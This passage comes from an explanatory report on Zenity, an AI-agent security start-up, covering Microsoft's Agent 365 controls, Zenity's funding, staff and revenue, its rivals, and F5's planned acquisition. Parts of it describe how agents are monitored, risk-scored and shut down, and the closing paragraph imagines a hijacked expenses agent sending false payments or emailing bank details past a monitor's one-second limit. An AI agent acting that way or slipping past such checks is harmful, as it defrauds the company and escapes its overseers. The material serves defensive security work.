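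Much of this overlaps with what Zenity sells. Defender and Intune, Microsoft's tools for protecting and managing computers, look for agents that employees have installed without permission. Entra, its identity service, can limit which websites an agent reaches and help block malicious prompts. At the launch, Microsoft also promised a June preview of a Defender feature that would block coding agents while they were running.

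In October Microsoft announced more controls, which Abdo (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presented as a way to contain the risk from agents. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* that the new features assess each agent's risk and can stop it from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut it down. Kovacs (2026) adds in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* that Microsoft would grant an agent access for one task at a time and tighten that access as the risk rose. On 17 November Microsoft (2026) put the continuously updated risk rating into preview and said organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365.

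Zenity has responded partly by connecting to its rival's product. In an undated post, Zenity says its warnings now appear inside Agent 365, and that security teams can open Zenity for the details. Nirav Shah, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Agent 365, called Zenity's focus "complementary". *防堵企業 AI 越權存取 Zenity 全面擴大微軟生態系安全防護* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says Zenity announced at Microsoft's Ignite conference, also on 17 November, that its data will help Microsoft calculate the new risk ratings. Zenity also widened its coverage to Copilot Cowork and to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

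Zenity also answers that large companies use agents from many suppliers. Even *Microsoft Ignite*, Zenity's page for visitors to Microsoft's 2025 conference, listed Google Gemini, Amazon Q and Salesforce Einstein alongside Microsoft 365 Copilot. By August 2026, Zenity also listed coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

This answer was stronger in 2025 than it is now. When Agent 365 went on sale, it included a preview feature that could find agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds. In November 2026 Microsoft said it was giving Microsoft identity records to agents from Salesforce, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies, and expected to finish in December. These records let a company see who owns an agent, apply access rules to it and cut it off.

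Zenity can still argue that it examines agents more closely than Microsoft does. Microsoft's tools for other suppliers' agents mostly cover identity, ownership and access, with records of activity on some platforms, while Zenity claims to judge individual actions. Some customers may also be unwilling to let one company both build their agents and decide whether they are safe. The Copilot Studio flaw, which Zenity found by copying one of Microsoft's own showcase agents, is a fair reason to have another company check them.

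Working with more suppliers makes Zenity less dependent on any one of them, but it still relies on Anthropic in much the same way to monitor Claude Enterprise. Microsoft would have little reason to shut Zenity out of Copilot Studio, since outside checks help Microsoft sell agents. The bigger risk to Zenity is probably that Agent 365 becomes good enough that customers who already pay for it see no need to buy anything else.

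## How large is Zenity now, where does it work and who has paid for it?

In December 2026 Zenity had about 260 employees. It did its research in Tel Aviv and ran its sales from New York. Investors had put about $185 million into the company since 2021, and most of them will make a large profit if regulators approve its sale to F5.

### The funding rounds

Like most start-ups, Zenity paid for its growth by selling shares to investors in successive rounds, called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. In the table, the seed round details come from VentureBeat and the rest come from Zenity's own announcements.

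| Round | Date | Sum | Lead investors | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | November 2021 | $5 million | Vertex Ventures and UpWest | Research and development, marketing and sales |
| Series A | September 2023 | $16.5 million | Intel Capital | Hiring engineers, security and product staff in Tel Aviv and a sales team in North America |
| Strategic investment | July 2024 | Undisclosed | M12 | Use of Microsoft's resources and joint sales planning |
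| Series B | October 2024 | $38 million | Third Point Ventures and DTCP | Hiring, and a programme for partner companies |
| Series C | August 2026 | $125 million | Norwest | Product development, Zenity Labs and expansion abroad |

The four disclosed sums add up to $184.5 million, which fits the $185 million total given by SiliconANGLE and by Globes, which cites PitchBook, a database of private companies' finances. SecurityWeek's *Zenity Raises $125 Million in Series C Funding* puts the total at $180 million, probably by adding $125 million to the $55 million total that Calcalist's *Zenity raises $38 million Series B to protect AI copilots* gave in October 2024. Zenity said "over $55 million" at the time, although its first three rounds already came to $59.5 million.

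The other rounds account for nearly all of each total, so either M12, Microsoft's fund, put in very little, or the $38 million includes its investment, or the totals omit it. They probably omit it, because the Series B announcement says that the round "follows" M12's investment, which suggests that the two were separate deals.

According to Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C*, about $10 million of the $125 million was a secondary sale, in which founders and employees sold some of their own shares and kept the proceeds. That left about $115 million for the company. A secondary sale lets people who have worked for years for a modest salary and shares turn some of those shares into cash.

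Some of the Series C investors already knew Zenity well. Yoni Greifman joined its board for Intel Capital in 2023, then moved to the investment firm Qumra Capital and, according to Globes, invested in Zenity again in August 2026. Qumra had put Zenity on its 2025 list of ten promising Israeli companies. SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Hitachi Ventures and LG Technology Ventures were new investors. Each belongs to a large Japanese or Korean group that could use Zenity's product itself.

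### What F5 is paying

When Zenity announced the Series C, Kliger would not tell Gordon what the company was worth, whether it was profitable or whether it might list on the stock market. Globes reported in December that the August round had valued Zenity at $500 million, and Deutscher, citing CTech, wrote that F5's $700 million price was $200 million above the last valuation. If the $500 million included the new money, the Series C investors bought a quarter of the company and their shares gained about 40% in four months.

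Israeli newspapers give a higher price. Globes reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in F5 shares. The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* puts the price at roughly $900 million, or nearly $1 billion with extra components and shares meant to keep employees from leaving.

Part of the gap may come from how F5 defines the price. According to EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026), the deal is on a "cash-free, debt-free basis", and the shares for employees are extra. In such a deal, the headline price covers only the business, and the buyer normally adds the company's cash and deducts its debts. Zenity had taken in about $115 million in August and probably still had much of it. If it had $50 million in the bank and no debts, F5 would pay $750 million in cash, and $150 million in shares for employees would bring the total to $900 million.

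This would reconcile F5's figure with the one in Globes, but neither company has confirmed it, and The Jerusalem Post counts the employees' shares on top of the $900 million. The $700 million is the safer figure to quote because F5 announced it to its shareholders.

Globes also reports that Vertex owns about 15% of Zenity, Intel Capital 12% to 13%, and UpWest 5% to 6%. It says Third Point Ventures, DTCP, Kliger and Bargury own about 10% each. A 10% stake would be worth $70 million at a valuation of $700 million, or $90 million at $900 million, but Globes says each founder will receive about $100 million in cash and tens of millions more in shares. The founders may be getting something extra for staying on, or one of the newspaper's figures may be wrong.

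F5 will pay with its own cash and a loan of up to $500 million from Bank of America, according to The Jerusalem Post. F5 expects to complete the purchase by April 2027. Kliger was Zenity's chief executive when F5 announced the deal. The press reports do not say what jobs he and Bargury will have afterwards.

### Staff and offices

Zenity grew slowly at first. It planned to double its original staff of 15 in 2022, but almost three years after its debut it had only 52.

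| Date | Employees | Of whom in Israel | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 15 | Not given | VentureBeat |
| October 2024 | 52 | 32 | Calcalist |
| April 2025 | 70 | Not given | Globes |
| August 2026 | More than 230 | About 150 | Calcalist |
| December 2026 | About 260 | 160 | The Jerusalem Post |

Zenity's staff more than tripled between April 2025 and August 2026, although the company announced no new funding until the end of that period. Customer payments probably covered a growing share of wages. The company then added about 30 people in the four months after the Series C. A little over 60% of the staff have worked in Israel throughout.

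Zenity said in August 2026 that its research and development centre was in Tel Aviv and that it ran sales and operations from New York, which is why Globes calls it a Tel Aviv company and Otto calls it a New York one. Otto says more than 30 of the staff are researchers at Zenity Labs, so roughly one employee in eight looks for flaws in AI products.

In April 2025 Globes also listed an office in Boston, which Zenity's August 2026 announcement does not mention. The company may have closed it or thought it too small to name. There seems to be no public notice of its closure, or of any new office since August.

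Zenity said it would use the Series C money to expand, particularly in Europe and Asia-Pacific. Kliger told Gordon that it already had a growing number of clients in Japan, Korea and Singapore, and that "the market is basically coming to us". The new Japanese and Korean investors could help with introductions there, much as Microsoft had done elsewhere. After the sale, F5 will decide how much of this plan to carry out.

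### Customers and revenue

Most of Zenity's customers are very large companies in fields such as finance, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, energy and manufacturing, according to its August 2026 announcement. Zenity says its oldest customers include "many Fortune 50 companies", but it names none of them and does not give its total number of customers. Norwest, which had just led a $125 million investment in Zenity, said the company had the largest number of successful installations among Fortune 1000 companies, but gave no figures.

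The announcement names only one customer, SoftBank Corp., a Japanese telecoms company. Its security chief, Tadashi Iida, said Zenity let it "confidently deploy AI agents across the enterprise". SoftBank Corp. belongs to the same group as SoftBank Vision Fund 2, which invested in Zenity in that round. Iida may well mean what he said, but praise from a customer with no link to an investor would be better evidence.

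Kliger told Calcalist in August that Zenity had "tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue". He said revenue had tripled in each of the past two years and was on track to triple again in 2026. When DTCP invested in October 2024, it also cited growth of "over 3x" a year.

If Zenity's revenue triples three years in a row to reach $30 million in 2026, it would have been $10 million in 2025, $3.3 million in 2024 and about $1.1 million in 2023, the year Intel Capital led a $16.5 million round. These figures are only an illustration, but they are consistent with Qumra's investment in Zenity. In Calcalist's *The top 10 Israeli startups to watch out for in 2025*, Qumra's managing partner said the firm invests when a company reaches around $10 million in annual revenue, and Qumra invested in Zenity the following year.

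Tripling revenue is much easier from a small base. In this example, Zenity needed about $2 million of new revenue to triple in 2024 and $20 million in 2026, and it would need another $60 million in 2027.

F5 does not seem to expect that. It forecasts that Zenity will add about $20 million to F5's revenue in the financial year ending in September 2027. If F5 completes the purchase at the end of March, that $20 million covers six months, which is equivalent to $40 million a year. If it completes in early January, the $20 million covers about nine months, or about $27 million a year. A company that had revenue of $30 million in 2026 and tripled it in 2027 would bring in about $45 million from April to September.

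F5 may simply be cautious, since listed companies like to beat their forecasts and customers often delay purchases while a supplier is being acquired. Kliger may also have been counting the yearly value of signed contracts, which is higher than recorded revenue in a fast-growing company. Still, F5's forecast gives reason to doubt that Zenity's revenue is far into the tens of millions, or that it will keep tripling. If Zenity's revenue were $40 million a year, F5 would be paying more than 17 times that amount.

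Zenity is probably not profitable, though it has not said. F5 told investors that the purchase would reduce F5's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, by about one percentage point this year. Deutscher reports that F5 attributes the drop to the cost of combining the two companies' technology and does not expect margins to grow again until its 2029 financial year. F5's figures do not separate that cost from any losses at Zenity.

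### Rankings and rivals

In April 2026 Gartner published a report whose title called Zenity "the Company to Beat in AI Agent Governance". Zenity quotes Gartner as basing this on the product's agent-centred design, its "intent-aware detection" and "continued end-user interest". These reasons suggest that Zenity has a suitable design and that buyers are asking about it, but they do not measure its market share or how often its software blocks the right action. Zenity's announcement includes Gartner's standard warning that its publications are opinions and that it does not endorse any supplier.

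Zenity also came tenth on the Globes list of Israel's most promising start-ups in 2025. Globes asked 80 investment funds to each choose one company from their own portfolio and four from outside it. The funds included Intel Capital, Third Point Ventures, UpWest and Vertex, which all owned shares in Zenity. The newspaper's editors made the final ranking, but it mostly reflects investors' good opinion of the company.

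Zenity's largest rivals are Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which already sell other security products to the same customers. Wiz, founded by Kliger's former managers at Microsoft, joined them in November 2026 with a product for finding hidden AI risks in large companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026).

Investors have also funded smaller competitors. Astrix Security, another Israeli company founded in 2021, controls the logins and permissions that AI agents and other software use. By early 2025 it had raised $85 million, well above Zenity's total at the time. AIR Security launched publicly in September 2026 with $50 million, according to Townsend's *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (2026). Like Zenity's software, AIR's checks agents' add-ons and tool connections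 for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. A month later, Rein Security raised $25 million to secure AI agents, according to Wheatley's *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (2026).

With so many suppliers, buyers have to guess which will last. If a start-up offers only a narrow feature, a larger company can easily copy or buy it. Justin Tibbs runs cybersecurity at Presidio, which sells and installs other firms' technology. He told Alspach for *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) that Presidio increasingly tries to separate such start-ups from those with long-term usefulness.

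### Why F5 wanted it

F5 has bought several such companies. In September 2025 it announced that it was buying CalypsoAI, which specializes in protecting AI models, for $180 million. Zenity's price is almost four times that. In June 2026 F5 launched its own AI Security Platform and announced that it had acquired SurePath AI, which finds the AI tools in use on a company's network (F5, 2026).

Other security companies have been making acquisitions too. CyberScoop, the trade site that Otto edits, reported that CrowdStrike was acquiring Fiddler and Dreadnode to add AI monitoring and testing to its products. In November CrowdStrike also agreed to pay $43.9 billion for the network security company Zscaler. That deal was about much more than AI, but it will make CrowdStrike, one of Zenity's main rivals, considerably larger.

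F5's products inspect traffic between applications and can stop a request in transit, but they have no information about what an agent is supposed to be doing. Zenity tries to work that out, but it depends on other suppliers to let it act. Otto quotes F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, who wrote in a blog post that "Zenity alone can enforce to the extent of its integrations." F5 plans to feed Zenity's information about each agent into its traffic controls, and to use traffic data to train the models Zenity uses to spot unusual behaviour.

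Suppose the expenses agent at Dana's company sends a false payment request to the company's payment system, which sits behind F5's equipment. Even if Zenity answered Copilot Studio too late to stop the agent, F5's software could still refuse the request. But if the agent instead emailed the bank details through Microsoft's mail service, the message might never pass through F5's equipment, and the one-second limit would matter as much as before.
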